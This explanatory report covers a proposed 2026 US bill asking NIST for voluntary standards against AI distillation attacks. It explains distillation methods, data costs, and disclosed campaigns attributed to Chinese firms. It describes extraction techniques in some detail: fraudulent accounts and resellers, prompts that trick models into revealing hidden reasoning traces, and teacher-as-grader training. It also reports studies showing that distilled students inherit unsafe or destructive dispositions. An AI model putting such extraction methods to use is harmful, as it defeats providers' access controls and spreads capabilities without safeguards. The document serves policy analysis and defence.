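# The AI Cyber Defense Act of October 2026 and AI distillation attacks

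## What the bill proposes and where it stands

The AI Cyber Defense Act is a bill in the US House of Representatives that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, write voluntary standards to help American AI companies stop foreign developers from training models on the outputs of American ones. The industry calls this practice a distillation attack. NIST would also convene an "AI Cybersecurity Roundtable" on using AI to defend critical infrastructure such as power, water, banking and hospitals. Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican from North Carolina, and George Whitesides, a Democrat from California, announced the bill on 22 October 2026. It has not become law.

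Most of the public detail comes from *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026), an article on the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop. Johnson saw the text before its release and interviewed Harrigan. The file name of the copy that CyberScoop linked includes "NIST Defensive AI Standards Act", "final" and the date 6 October 2026, so the sponsors had apparently settled the wording about two weeks before they announced the bill, under a title that described its contents better.

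Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced a different bill with the same name, H.R. 10519, on 21 September 2026. It would pay for infrastructure operators to use advanced AI models to defend themselves (Starks, 2026, *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal*).

### Terms

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher many questions and trains the student to answer as the teacher did. AI companies routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones that keep much of the original's ability, and this practice is uncontroversial. Distillation becomes an attack when the developer doesn't have permission from the teacher's owner. The developer usually sends the questions through accounts that hide its identity. Some writers call this "adversarial distillation" or a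 "model extraction attack."

The bill matters mainly to companies with closed models, which outsiders can query but whose weights they cannot download. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and no one can run the model without them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their frontier models (the most capable at a given time) closed. Customers reach these models through a chat page or an API, which lets their software send requests to the model and receive its answers.

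This arrangement protects the model's weights but not its answers, which distillation uses to train another model. A company that sells access to a model cannot withhold the answers, because they are what customers pay for. Whatever NIST recommended would have to make copying harder while keeping the service usable for ordinary customers, some of whom also send very large numbers of requests.

Much of the work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, consists of developers building on one another's models, often through distillation that the original developer permits. Johnson notes that NIST would have to distinguish attacks from this kind of sharing before it could write anything else.

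### What NIST would have to do

NIST develops measurements, technical standards and guidance, but it cannot fine AI companies or order them to change their products. Companies still often turn to its AI guidance for common language or standards because no federal AI regulations exist, according to *NIST's AI standards eyed as inspiration for federal regulation* (Gross, 2025). Within NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models and works with their developers. The work on distillation would fit naturally there, although Johnson describes the duties as NIST's and does not mention CAISI.

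The duty on distillation is to develop voluntary industry standards and best practices for preventing attacks by what the bill calls "entities of concern". These are foreign persons and organisations headquartered in Russia, China, Iran or North Korea, or directed by a company there. The director of NIST could also designate others by name. Johnson reports no sanction or trade restriction that would follow from a designation, so on his account the term only identifies whose attacks the standards are meant to prevent.

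The roundtable would bring together members from government and the AI industry to develop voluntary standards for using AI to defend critical infrastructure, such as water utilities and hospitals. This work could go ahead even if nobody distilled American models any more. Harrigan told Johnson that he wants frontier AI companies to take part, along with software and hardware security experts who could act as independent voices. He wants the roundtable to produce standards that an organisation could take "off-the-shelf".

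Both tasks would be compulsory for NIST, but using the results would be voluntary. On Johnson's description, NIST would have to produce the standards, and AI companies could use them, adapt them or leave them alone. Another NIST bill works in the same way. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* provides that the director of NIST "shall carry out" a programme to support the voluntary reporting of flaws in AI systems. The word "shall" legally binds the director, but an AI company could report no flaws without breaking any law.

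### Deadlines, money and penalties

Johnson doesn't mention a deadline for the standards, a requirement for NIST to report to Congress, funding, or an end date for the roundtable. This is only weak evidence that the bill lacks them, since news articles on new bills often skip such clauses. But they matter a good deal to what the bill could achieve, so they are the first part of the text to check.

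The bill gives NIST a deadline for the standards, and NIST has produced AI guidance on a deadline before. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave NIST 270 days to produce several pieces of guidance. NIST released drafts for public comment the following April, and the Commerce Department announced three final documents on the 270th day. Without a deadline, NIST would have to fit the standards around its other work while the methods of copying kept changing.

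A bill of this kind can authorise spending, which sets a ceiling and signals intent, but the money is available only if Congress later appropriates it. Starks makes this point about Gottheimer's bill, which specifies an amount. If the Harrigan and Whitesides bill does not, NIST would have to find the staff and testing capacity within its existing budget. A reporting requirement would cost little by comparison and would give members of Congress a fixed occasion to ask how far the work had progressed and whether any company was following the advice.

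The absence of penalties is more certain, because the standards are voluntary. A company that ignored them would break no law unless another statute or a contract required it to comply. A federal agency might, for example, write the standards into the terms on which it buys AI services. Johnson also reports no new right to sue, no protection from lawsuits for companies that follow the standards, and no punishment for foreign developers that copy models. The distillation half of the bill would only help owners of closed models defend against copying, by making it slower and more expensive.

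Some analysts think this leaves out the more important half of the problem. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argues that industry defences are necessary but can neither impose the consequences that would change an adversary's incentives nor fully solve the coordination problems that attackers exploit. A common standard might help with coordination, since companies that follow the same practices leave attackers fewer weak targets. It can do very little about incentives beyond making each attempt more expensive.

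In June 2025 Harrigan introduced H.R. 4081, which would set a minimum prison sentence of 15 years for defence-related espionage on behalf of the same four countries, according to NTD's *House Republican Introduces Bill to Increase Penalties for Spies* (2025). But American courts can imprison only defendants they can reach, and the people who run a distillation campaign may never set foot in the United States. That is at least one practical reason to begin with the companies that own the models.

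### Progress and calendar

Harrigan introduced the bill with Whitesides on 22 October, according to a press release from his office that Targeted News Service carried the same day. To introduce a bill, a member only has to file the text. The clerk then assigns it a number, and the Speaker refers it to one or more committees, where most bills stay. Johnson names no sponsors besides Harrigan and Whitesides, and gives neither a bill number nor a committee. The likely committee is Science, Space and Technology, which has jurisdiction over NIST under House rules. NTD listed Harrigan as a member of that committee in 2025. A seat on the committee helps a sponsor ask for a hearing, but the chair decides whether to hold one.

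No one has reported any step beyond the bill's introduction. To become law, it would still need to get out of committee, pass the House, pass the Senate in identical form and receive the president's signature. Any bill that has not become law when the 119th Congress ends at noon on 3 January 2027 lapses. That is a little over ten weeks after the announcement, and the November elections took up much of that time. Small and uncontroversial measures are sometimes added to a large bill that has to pass, such as the annual defence authorisation. That would be this bill's most plausible route before January, though the chance is small.

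A lapse would not necessarily end the proposal. Members often reintroduce the same text in the next Congress, where it gets a new number, gathers cosponsors again and restarts in committee. A member of the new House would have to introduce it. If Harrigan and Whitesides both have seats, they can file the bill again in the first days of January. If only one of them does, he will need a new partner from the other party to keep it bipartisan.

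Whitesides and Harrigan were both still active on AI after the elections. On 19 November, Whitesides and two colleagues launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group of members that plans, among other things, to endorse existing bipartisan bills. The announcement, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Whitesides, 2026), lists Harrigan as a founding member and does not mention the AI Cyber Defense Act. In *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, Smalley (2026) counted seven Republicans among the 26 founding members and thought the number notable given the White House's opposition to regulating AI. The caucus cannot move a bill out of committee, but it can offer a ready list of possible cosponsors from both parties, which a reintroduced bill would need early.

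The two sponsors had already worked on related legislation. Representative George Whitesides named Harrigan as a cosponsor of a July 2026 bill on how AI companies coordinate over security risks. It covers both information sharing through bodies such as CAISI and agreements to delay or limit the release of high-risk models. On 23 November, Whitesides and Gottheimer introduced a separate bill, the Cyber Resilience for Critical Infrastructure Act. According to the press release in Targeted News Service, it would help utilities, hospitals and water systems patch weaknesses faster and isolate systems they cannot patch quickly. That bill covers the same subject as the roundtable, so a later version of the AI Cyber Defense Act might keep the distillation standards and drop the roundtable.

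The politics of any reintroduction have also changed since October. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reported on 2 December that House Democrats had signalled that they want to investigate AI companies and push new regulations, after frontier models carried out hacks on their own during testing. Republicans answered that the federal government is not enforcing the laws it already has. A bill that asks NIST for voluntary standards offends neither side, which may be its best chance of passing, but members who want binding rules could easily decide it does too little to deserve committee time.

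## How distillation copies a model's abilities

To distill a model, a developer chooses prompts that cover the skills it wants, collects the teacher's answers, discards the ones it considers bad, and trains the student to produce the rest.

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) published a full recipe of this kind in *OpenThoughts* after more than 1,000 experiments. Their teachers were open-weight models, so they attacked no one's service, but an attacker would follow the same steps. They tested 27 sources of coding questions, 21 of maths questions and 14 of science questions, including contest archives, online forums and questions written by another model. One or two good sources per subject produced better students than a blend of eight or sixteen. Asking the teacher each question many times also helped, because it multiplied the data at least sixteenfold without new questions.

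Guha and colleagues tried many ways of removing the teacher's wrong answers, but surprisingly, none improved the student significantly. It seems that a developer can copy a skill without being able to check the answers, at least when the teacher is usually right. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (2026) that getting prompts is often the hardest part today. He says such a dataset usually has around a million of them.

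The best model isn't always the best teacher. Guha and colleagues found that students trained on outputs from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, did better than those trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, although R1 itself scored higher on the same tests. The teacher's own strength mattered more in *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), a project on models that handle images as well as text, where the two stronger teachers raised scores by at least 4.5 points on average. An attacker might still do well by distilling a model other than a company's newest, and a standard that protected only the flagship would not cover that attack.

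### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave distillation its name. They wanted to compress large models, or groups of models whose predictions they averaged, into one small enough to serve many users. Their models sorted images and sounds into classes. Such a model computes a score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

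$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here *z* is a logit and *q* is the resulting probability. *T* is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly over the classes.

In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a good model shown a photograph of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a very small probability and "carrot" a far smaller one. Those two probabilities carry information about how the model generalises that the label "BMW" alone does not. Suppose the teacher's logits for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 5 and 0. At temperature 1 the probabilities are 99.3%, 0.67% and 0.0045%, and the last two are too small to influence training much. At temperature 5 the three probabilities become 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%.

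The student then trains to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from their targets. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, the loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\alpha) \log q_y^{(1)} + \alpha\, T^2 \sum_i p_i^{(T)} \log \frac{p_i^{(T)}}{q_i^{(T)}}$$

Here *p* is the teacher's probability for a class and *q* is the student's, each at the temperature shown in brackets. The first term is the ordinary loss on the correct label *y*, which is the negative logarithm of the student's probability for *y*. The sum in the second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the teacher and student give identical probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more. The weight α balances the two terms, and the factor *T*² compensates for the weaker training signal at high temperatures.

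One student might have the teacher's logits, 10, 5 and 0, while another has 10, 0 and 5. The second would be more likely to mistake the car for a carrot than for a truck. Both give "BMW" a probability of 99.3%, so each has a loss of 0.007 on the label, and training on labels alone would not distinguish them. At temperature 5, the divergence from the teacher is zero for the first student and 0.155 for the second, or 3.9 after multiplying by the factor of 25. Training on the full loss would therefore correct the second student's mistake.

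Hinton and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained on labels made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. In another run, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. The smaller network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after they adjusted a single number, its bias against answering "3". It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities that the large network gave to "3" on pictures of other digits.

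### Training on text alone

A language model solves a classification problem of this sort at every step. It assigns a probability to each token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary, draws one token, and repeats the process. A developer that distils its own model can use all of these probabilities, but a customer of a closed model usually can't. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide*, most frontier models do not expose their logits (the scores from which the probabilities are calculated). *SODA* (2026), a paper on distillation from closed models, treats text-only access as the practical reality with GPT-5 and Claude.

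In the example above, such a customer would see only the word "BMW". Asking the same question repeatedly would reveal the common alternatives but hardly any of the rare ones. At temperature 1, it would take about 22,000 attempts on average to get "carrot" once.

As the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the teacher's spread of probabilities then collapses to a single token with probability 1, and the loss reduces to ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's text:

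$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The first sum runs over pairs of a prompt *x* and the teacher's answer *y*, the second over the tokens of the answer, and θ stands for the student's weights. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 20%, that token adds 1.61 to the loss, compared with 0.22 at 80%. Over millions or billions of tokens, training adjusts the weights to make the teacher's choices more probable. Developers use the same procedure on text written by people, so an attacker needs no special software. But each token of text carries less information than a full set of probabilities, so the attacker needs more text.

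### Reasoning traces

Many current models write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, while they work towards an answer. The trace can give the student hundreds or thousands of tokens that show the method, while the final answer gives it only a few tokens. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) compares students trained on full traces with students trained on final answers only. GSM8K is a set of school word problems, and MATH is a set of competition problems.

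| Student | GSM8K, traces | GSM8K, answers only | MATH, traces | MATH, answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1% | 4.2% | 8.2% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7% | 5.2% | 15.4% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9% | 6.1% | 44.2% | 10.4% |

The number at the end of each name is the model's size in billions of weights. Part of the gap probably arises because a student model trained only on final answers learns to answer immediately, without working through the problem.

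Owners of closed models have responded by hiding traces or showing customers only a summary, but a student model can still learn from the summaries. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B on reasoning summaries from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Its GSM8K score rose from 0.8% to between 52% and 55%, depending on the teacher. The same student reached about 58% when trained on the full traces of an open-weight teacher, so hiding the details gave little protection. On MATH, the student reached only 12% to 16% with summaries, but full traces did no better in the table above, so the limit there seems to be the student rather than the summaries.

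Lambert takes a different view of work at the frontier. He says developers bypass the API's intended behaviour to get the original reasoning tokens, and that the data would be very hard to train on without them. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes prompts that trick models into revealing their reasoning. Both views may well be right, because a summary can contain nearly every step of a school word problem but little of a coding task that took the teacher hours.

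*NaturalThoughts* (2025) found that student models improved consistently as they trained on more traces, even when the traces were picked at random. It also argues that traces can give a student new reasoning steps to explore in the next stage of training, reinforcement learning.

### The teacher as grader

In reinforcement learning, the student attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A simple program can score a sum, but according to CNAS, it takes a highly capable model to judge whether an entire codebase has been converted to another programming language without breaking. A developer can send the student's attempts to a closed model for grading. CNAS also describes developers using the teacher to find errors and duplicates in the student's training data. The student doesn't imitate the teacher's text in either case, so to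 an outside observer these uses look quite different from distillation by imitation.

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, built a grading system that needs only text. For each problem the teacher writes four answers and the student eight. The teacher compares the two groups and draws up between 4 and 12 criteria, each with a weight, that reflect what the student's answers lack. It then checks each of the student's answers against each criterion, without being told where the answer came from. The reward for answer *i* is the weighted share of criteria that it meets:

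$$r_i = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, v_{i,k}}{\sum_k w_k + \epsilon}$$

Here *w* is a criterion's weight, *v* is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In one example, the weights add up to 22. A partly correct solution met criteria worth 17 and scored 0.77, while a solution with an invented derivation met criteria worth 5 and scored 0.23. A grader that gave each solution a single overall mark put them much closer together, at 0.70 and 0.55.

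Hong and colleagues compared grading through text with older methods, using an open-weight teacher whose probabilities they could read. The student, Qwen3-4B, averaged 15.6% on four competition maths tests before training, and the teacher scored 56.5%. Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers raised the student's average only to 17.3%. Training the student on its own attempts, with the teacher's probabilities as feedback, raised it to 32.8%, and grading through text raised it to 45.9%.

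That result is surprising because probabilities give feedback on every token, whereas a reward is one number for the whole attempt. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) gives this as the reason developers favour probabilities when they distil their own models. Hong and colleagues found that the extra detail can mislead. The teacher's probabilities were higher for fluent text in its own style, and on a fixed set of attempts they ranked a correct answer above a wrong one only 35% of the time, which is worse than chance, compared with 90% for the rubric. If this holds beyond maths, withholding probabilities gives the owner of a closed model little protection against a developer willing to pay for grading.

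Results from another text-only method depend on the test, because a student can learn to sound like its teacher in conversation without acquiring much of its ability. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to tell the student's answers from the teacher's and rewarded the student for fooling it. Their 14-billion-weight student became comparable to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, on a chat evaluation scored by another model. But when Hong and colleagues applied the method to Qwen3-4B, its score on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition for school students, rose only from 24.2% to 27.5%.

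Lambert doubts that Chinese companies use the strongest closed models as graders, because the grades are messy and grading would cost too much. The rubric method can need 96 verdicts for a single problem (12 criteria for each of 8 answers). That is affordable for short maths problems, but it would cost far more if the grader had to read a long coding session in full for each attempt.

### What the data costs

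Fine-tuning data is cheap by comparison. Suppose a developer wants 10 million exchanges with answers of 2,000 tokens each, or 20 billion output tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $40 per million output tokens, so the answers would cost $800,000. OpenAI's *Flagship models* page lists the same price for GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5, at $20 per million, would cost $400,000. Anthropic halves its prices for customers who can wait for their answers, which would reduce the two Claude totals to $400,000 and $200,000. Prompts of 200 tokens each would add only $16,000 with Fable 5.2 at the standard rate.

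The cost depends heavily on the length of the answers. CNAS cites an estimate by Lambert that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic attributed to Chinese companies contained between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,000 to 25,000 per exchange. If all of those were output tokens, 10 million exchanges of that length would cost between $3.75 million and $10 million at $40 per million output tokens.

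A developer might also need far fewer tokens. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that distilling DeepSeek-R1 takes about 4 billion tokens, which would cost $160,000 at the same price. CNAS puts the cost of current frontier training runs at hundreds of millions of dollars. Even the ordinary $800,000 purchase is well under 1% of that, so the price of tokens will not deter a serious developer. Getting and keeping access to the model is harder, and a standard could more plausibly affect access than price.

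### What the student gains and what it still needs

The gains on particular tests can be very large, and they are uneven:

| Experiment | Student | Training material | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guha and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.2 million answers with traces | AIME 2025 | 8.0% | 53.3% |
| Guha and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | the same | GPQA Diamond | 24.6% | 53.7% |
| Guha and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | the same | Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 12.7% | 10.2% |
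| Hong and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | grading by GPT-5.2-chat, about 17,000 maths problems | AIME 2024 | 24.2% | 65.0% |
| Hong and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | grading by GPT-5.2-chat, about 20,000 science problems | GPQA Diamond | 35.7% | 36.5% |

GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions with four options each, and Humanity's Last Exam covers expert knowledge in many fields. The students improved most on problems they could solve by learning a method of working. Qwen2.5-7B started at the level of guessing on GPQA, so much of its gain may come from learning to use science it had already absorbed. Qwen3-4B started higher and gained almost nothing. Distillation didn't help at all on Humanity's Last Exam, where the facts are obscure. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's "mini" models similarly often do worse than the full-sized ones on tasks that need a lot of recall. A few billion tokens of answers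 can't replace the trillions of tokens that a large model reads in its initial training.

The student's size also limits how much of the teacher's ability it can pick up. DeepSeek distilled R1, which uses 37 billion weights for each token, into a series of smaller Qwen models. According to Epoch AI, R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, while the 32-billion-weight student scored 72.6%, the 7-billion one 55.5% and the 1.5-billion one 28.9%. The student's quality before distillation also matters. In the comparison of traces and bare answers above, Qwen2.5-1.5B outperformed Llama-3.2-3B, a model twice as large, after the same kind of training.

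A developer therefore has to build or obtain a strong base model before distillation helps much, and more work remains afterwards. Lambert describes fine-tuning on a teacher's answers as the start of a long process that includes extensive reinforcement learning. He thinks distillation is becoming less important as that later stage grows, and that its best use now is to get a model started in a new field where American companies are far ahead.

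Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. Many Chinese companies face a roughly tenfold gap in computing power, so distillation alone would narrow the gap but not close it. The teacher model's owner can also keep its best model private so that others can't distill it.

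CNAS thinks the gains are larger in practice, because a better fine-tuned student learns more from reinforcement learning and can produce better data for the next model. It also argues that Chinese companies in a highly competitive market would be unlikely to spend so much effort on something that didn't help them. This is reasonable evidence that distillation helps, but it gives little indication of how much. CNAS concedes that measuring the effect directly would mean training the same large model twice, with and without the distilled data. Until somebody does that, the firm numbers come from small student models, mostly on maths.

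### Whether safeguards carry over

Owners of closed models train them to refuse dangerous requests. A student model can copy refusals only if its training data includes them, and a developer who wants coding skill has little reason to provoke refusals or keep them in the data. Some safeguards are also outside the model. Anthropic automatically routes many flagged queries about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2* page. A student model can't learn this routing from the answers, but a copier would get weaker material on those subjects because of it.

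Distillation can also damage a student's existing safeguards. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), students trained on harmless tasks became more useful but also more willing to comply with harmful requests. Deliberately copying safe behaviour may not fix this. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) trained students on safe answers that OpenAI's o1-mini gave to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals), and the students became easier to jailbreak. One suggested reason is that training magnified the teacher's 3.1% failure rate.

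*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that distilled reasoning models did worse than ordinary instruction-trained models on some safety measures and better on another. On harmless prompts, the distilled models produced stereotypes more often (10.5% against 4.9%) and toxic text slightly more often (20.3% against 17.7%). But under one kind of attack, they leaked private information in 49.7% of cases, against 96.5% for the ordinary models.

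A teacher's general disposition seems to pass to the student more readily than its refusals do. In *Imprinting* (2026), researchers altered a teacher to accept harm, then trained students on its answers to prompts that contained no harmful requests. Those students were less inclined to avoid harm than students of the unaltered teacher. Filtering the data, rewriting the answers and giving the students general safety training afterwards all failed to remove the difference. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes a similar effect in agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Students of a destructive teacher mostly obeyed explicit prohibitions but tended to act destructively when their instructions were ambiguous. Inspecting the training data did not reveal the problem.

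A student of a cautious American model might pick up some of its caution in the same way, but a developer could not rely on that and would have to train and test for safety separately. The same is true when the teacher is an open-weight model or the developer's own. Stopping distillation attacks would therefore slow the spread of abilities to models with weak safeguards, but it would not make those models safer.

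## What is known about distillation campaigns against American models

How far a standard could slow that spread depends on how much copying goes on and how much the copiers gain from it. Nearly all the public evidence comes from the US government and from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which sell the models. They have described their evidence but have not published the records behind it. Even complete records would show only who sent requests to a model and what they asked for, not what they did with the answers.

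### The companies' disclosures

OpenAI began complaining privately about DeepSeek soon after the Chinese company released its R1 model in January 2025. It later took the complaint to Congress in a memo to the House Select Committee on China. OpenAI made the memo public on 12 February 2026, according to *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge* describes an internal review that pointed to accounts associated with DeepSeek employees. Those accounts had reached OpenAI's models through outside services that hid the source of the requests. OpenAI also complained of unauthorised resellers, and linked most distillation to China and some to Russia.

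OpenAI's firmest claim in the memo, reported in Reuters' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, is that it knew DeepSeek employees had developed code to collect outputs for distillation. But Bloomberg does not report how many accounts or requests were involved, or how OpenAI matched accounts to employees. DeepSeek did not respond to either news agency.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published the same day, describes one campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently to reproduce its reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning traces. It blamed such attempts on unnamed companies and researchers around the world. It saw no direct attacks on frontier models during 2025 from the hacking and propaganda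 groups it tracks. The report is good evidence that people try to copy closed models, but it does not attribute these attempts to China in particular.

Anthropic gave far more detail on 23 February in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so the three had bought access from resellers. Anthropic said it was highly confident in all three attributions, citing IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, corroboration from other companies that had seen the same actors.

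| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Link to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions | Metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of software tools | Metadata and infrastructure, with timing that fitted its public product plans |

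The MiniMax case is the strongest of the three because Anthropic observed the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which looks much more like gathering training data than using Claude for everyday work. Outsiders can't confirm this because, although MiniMax's release dates are public, Anthropic didn't give the dates of the campaign or name the models, and the one prompt it published is an approximation.

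The counts could be too high or too low. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, and Anthropic did not explain how it separated the two. CNAS points out that the published figures cover only the campaigns that companies detected and chose to disclose. Anthropic may also see little or nothing of a request made through a cloud provider such as Amazon.

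Just Security, a law and policy site, treats OpenAI's memo as corroboration of Anthropic's findings. This is fair for DeepSeek, since the two competitors separately traced accounts to its employees. But the memo, at least as Bloomberg describes it, does not corroborate the much larger figures for Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic also used its announcement to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it has long supported, which is a reason to want independent confirmation but not to assume the numbers are false.

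On 23 April Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, also accused foreign entities, primarily in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, called the claims "entirely baseless" and a smear on the country's AI industry, according to The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper.

Anthropic's largest case came in June and concerned Alibaba, the e-commerce company whose AI lab makes the Qwen models. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a letter from Anthropic to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee. According to the letter, operators affiliated with Alibaba used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to run more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. If the traffic was spread evenly, each account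 sent about 26 requests a day. A busy programmer could easily send more, so no single account's volume would have looked suspicious.

Freifeld gives the dates and totals but doesn't explain why Anthropic links the operators to Alibaba. Alibaba did not immediately respond. This campaign began two months after Anthropic announced stronger defences and was nearly twice the size of the three earlier campaigns combined.

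### Fable and Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Six days later, Kratsios wrote on X, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). According to Johnson's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Kratsios also claimed in the post that Moonshot had built an internal platform for switching between methods of access and had trained models on GB300 servers, which contain advanced Nvidia chips. He did not explain how the government got this information, and Moonshot did not answer Johnson's request for comment.

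Anthropic probably could not detect a platform inside Moonshot from its logs. The government may therefore have learned of it from an informant or intercepted messages, which would be a good reason to keep the evidence secret. Secrecy would also prevent anyone outside the government from judging how good the evidence is.

Freifeld reports that Anthropic disabled Fable worldwide after the Commerce Department restricted it on 12 June. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) lists a price for Fable on the day K3 came out, so Anthropic had apparently restored access by then. Moonshot could have collected data before the shutdown, after it, or both. But K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and the initial training of so large a model probably takes months, so Moonshot must have built most of K3 without Fable's outputs and could have used them only in the later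 stages.

Examining K3 doesn't settle whether it was distilled from Fable. Moonshot published the weights and code but not the training data, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. A researcher could test whether K3 writes or reasons like Claude, but a resemblance would be weak evidence of distillation from Fable. K3 might have picked it up from older Claude models, or from the large amount of Claude's writing that people have posted online.

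China's government first responded on 27 July. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce said that the accusations had no evidence or legal basis. The ministry argued that copying cannot explain Chinese models because they come out very soon after American ones and some already lead the world. The short interval is a poor argument against copying because, if Anthropic is right about MiniMax, a company can start collecting answers from a new American model within a day of its release.

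The ministry's claim that American companies distil Chinese models is better supported. Fortune reports that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early fine-tuning data for its Inkling model. However, Moonshot publishes K2.5's weights, so Thinking Machines didn't need a reseller or a false identity. Johnson describes a more awkward double standard, in that American companies built their models largely by collecting other people's work from the internet, mostly without consent or payment, and several now face lawsuits over it. This weakens their moral complaint against Moonshot, but it doesn't affect whether Moonshot copied Fable.

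### The September advisory

On 8 September three US security agencies made the most detailed accusation so far. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, and the FBI named six companies and listed the American models that each had distilled. The document, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), has these main findings:

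| Company | Period | Teachers | Purpose or amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12 models from the Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok families | Reasoning, legal work, writing and agents, for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | since mid-2025 | 18 entries from the same four families | Coding, maths and reinforcement learning; GPT-4o data for Kimi K2 and Fable 5 data for K3 |
| Alibaba | late 2025 | Claude models and GPT-5 | Coding, customer service, images and characters |
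| MiniMax | late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models | Reasoning traces and coding, for M2 |
| StepFun | late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude models and versions of GPT-5 | Coding and agents, for Step 4 |
| Z.AI | by mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | Billions of tokens |

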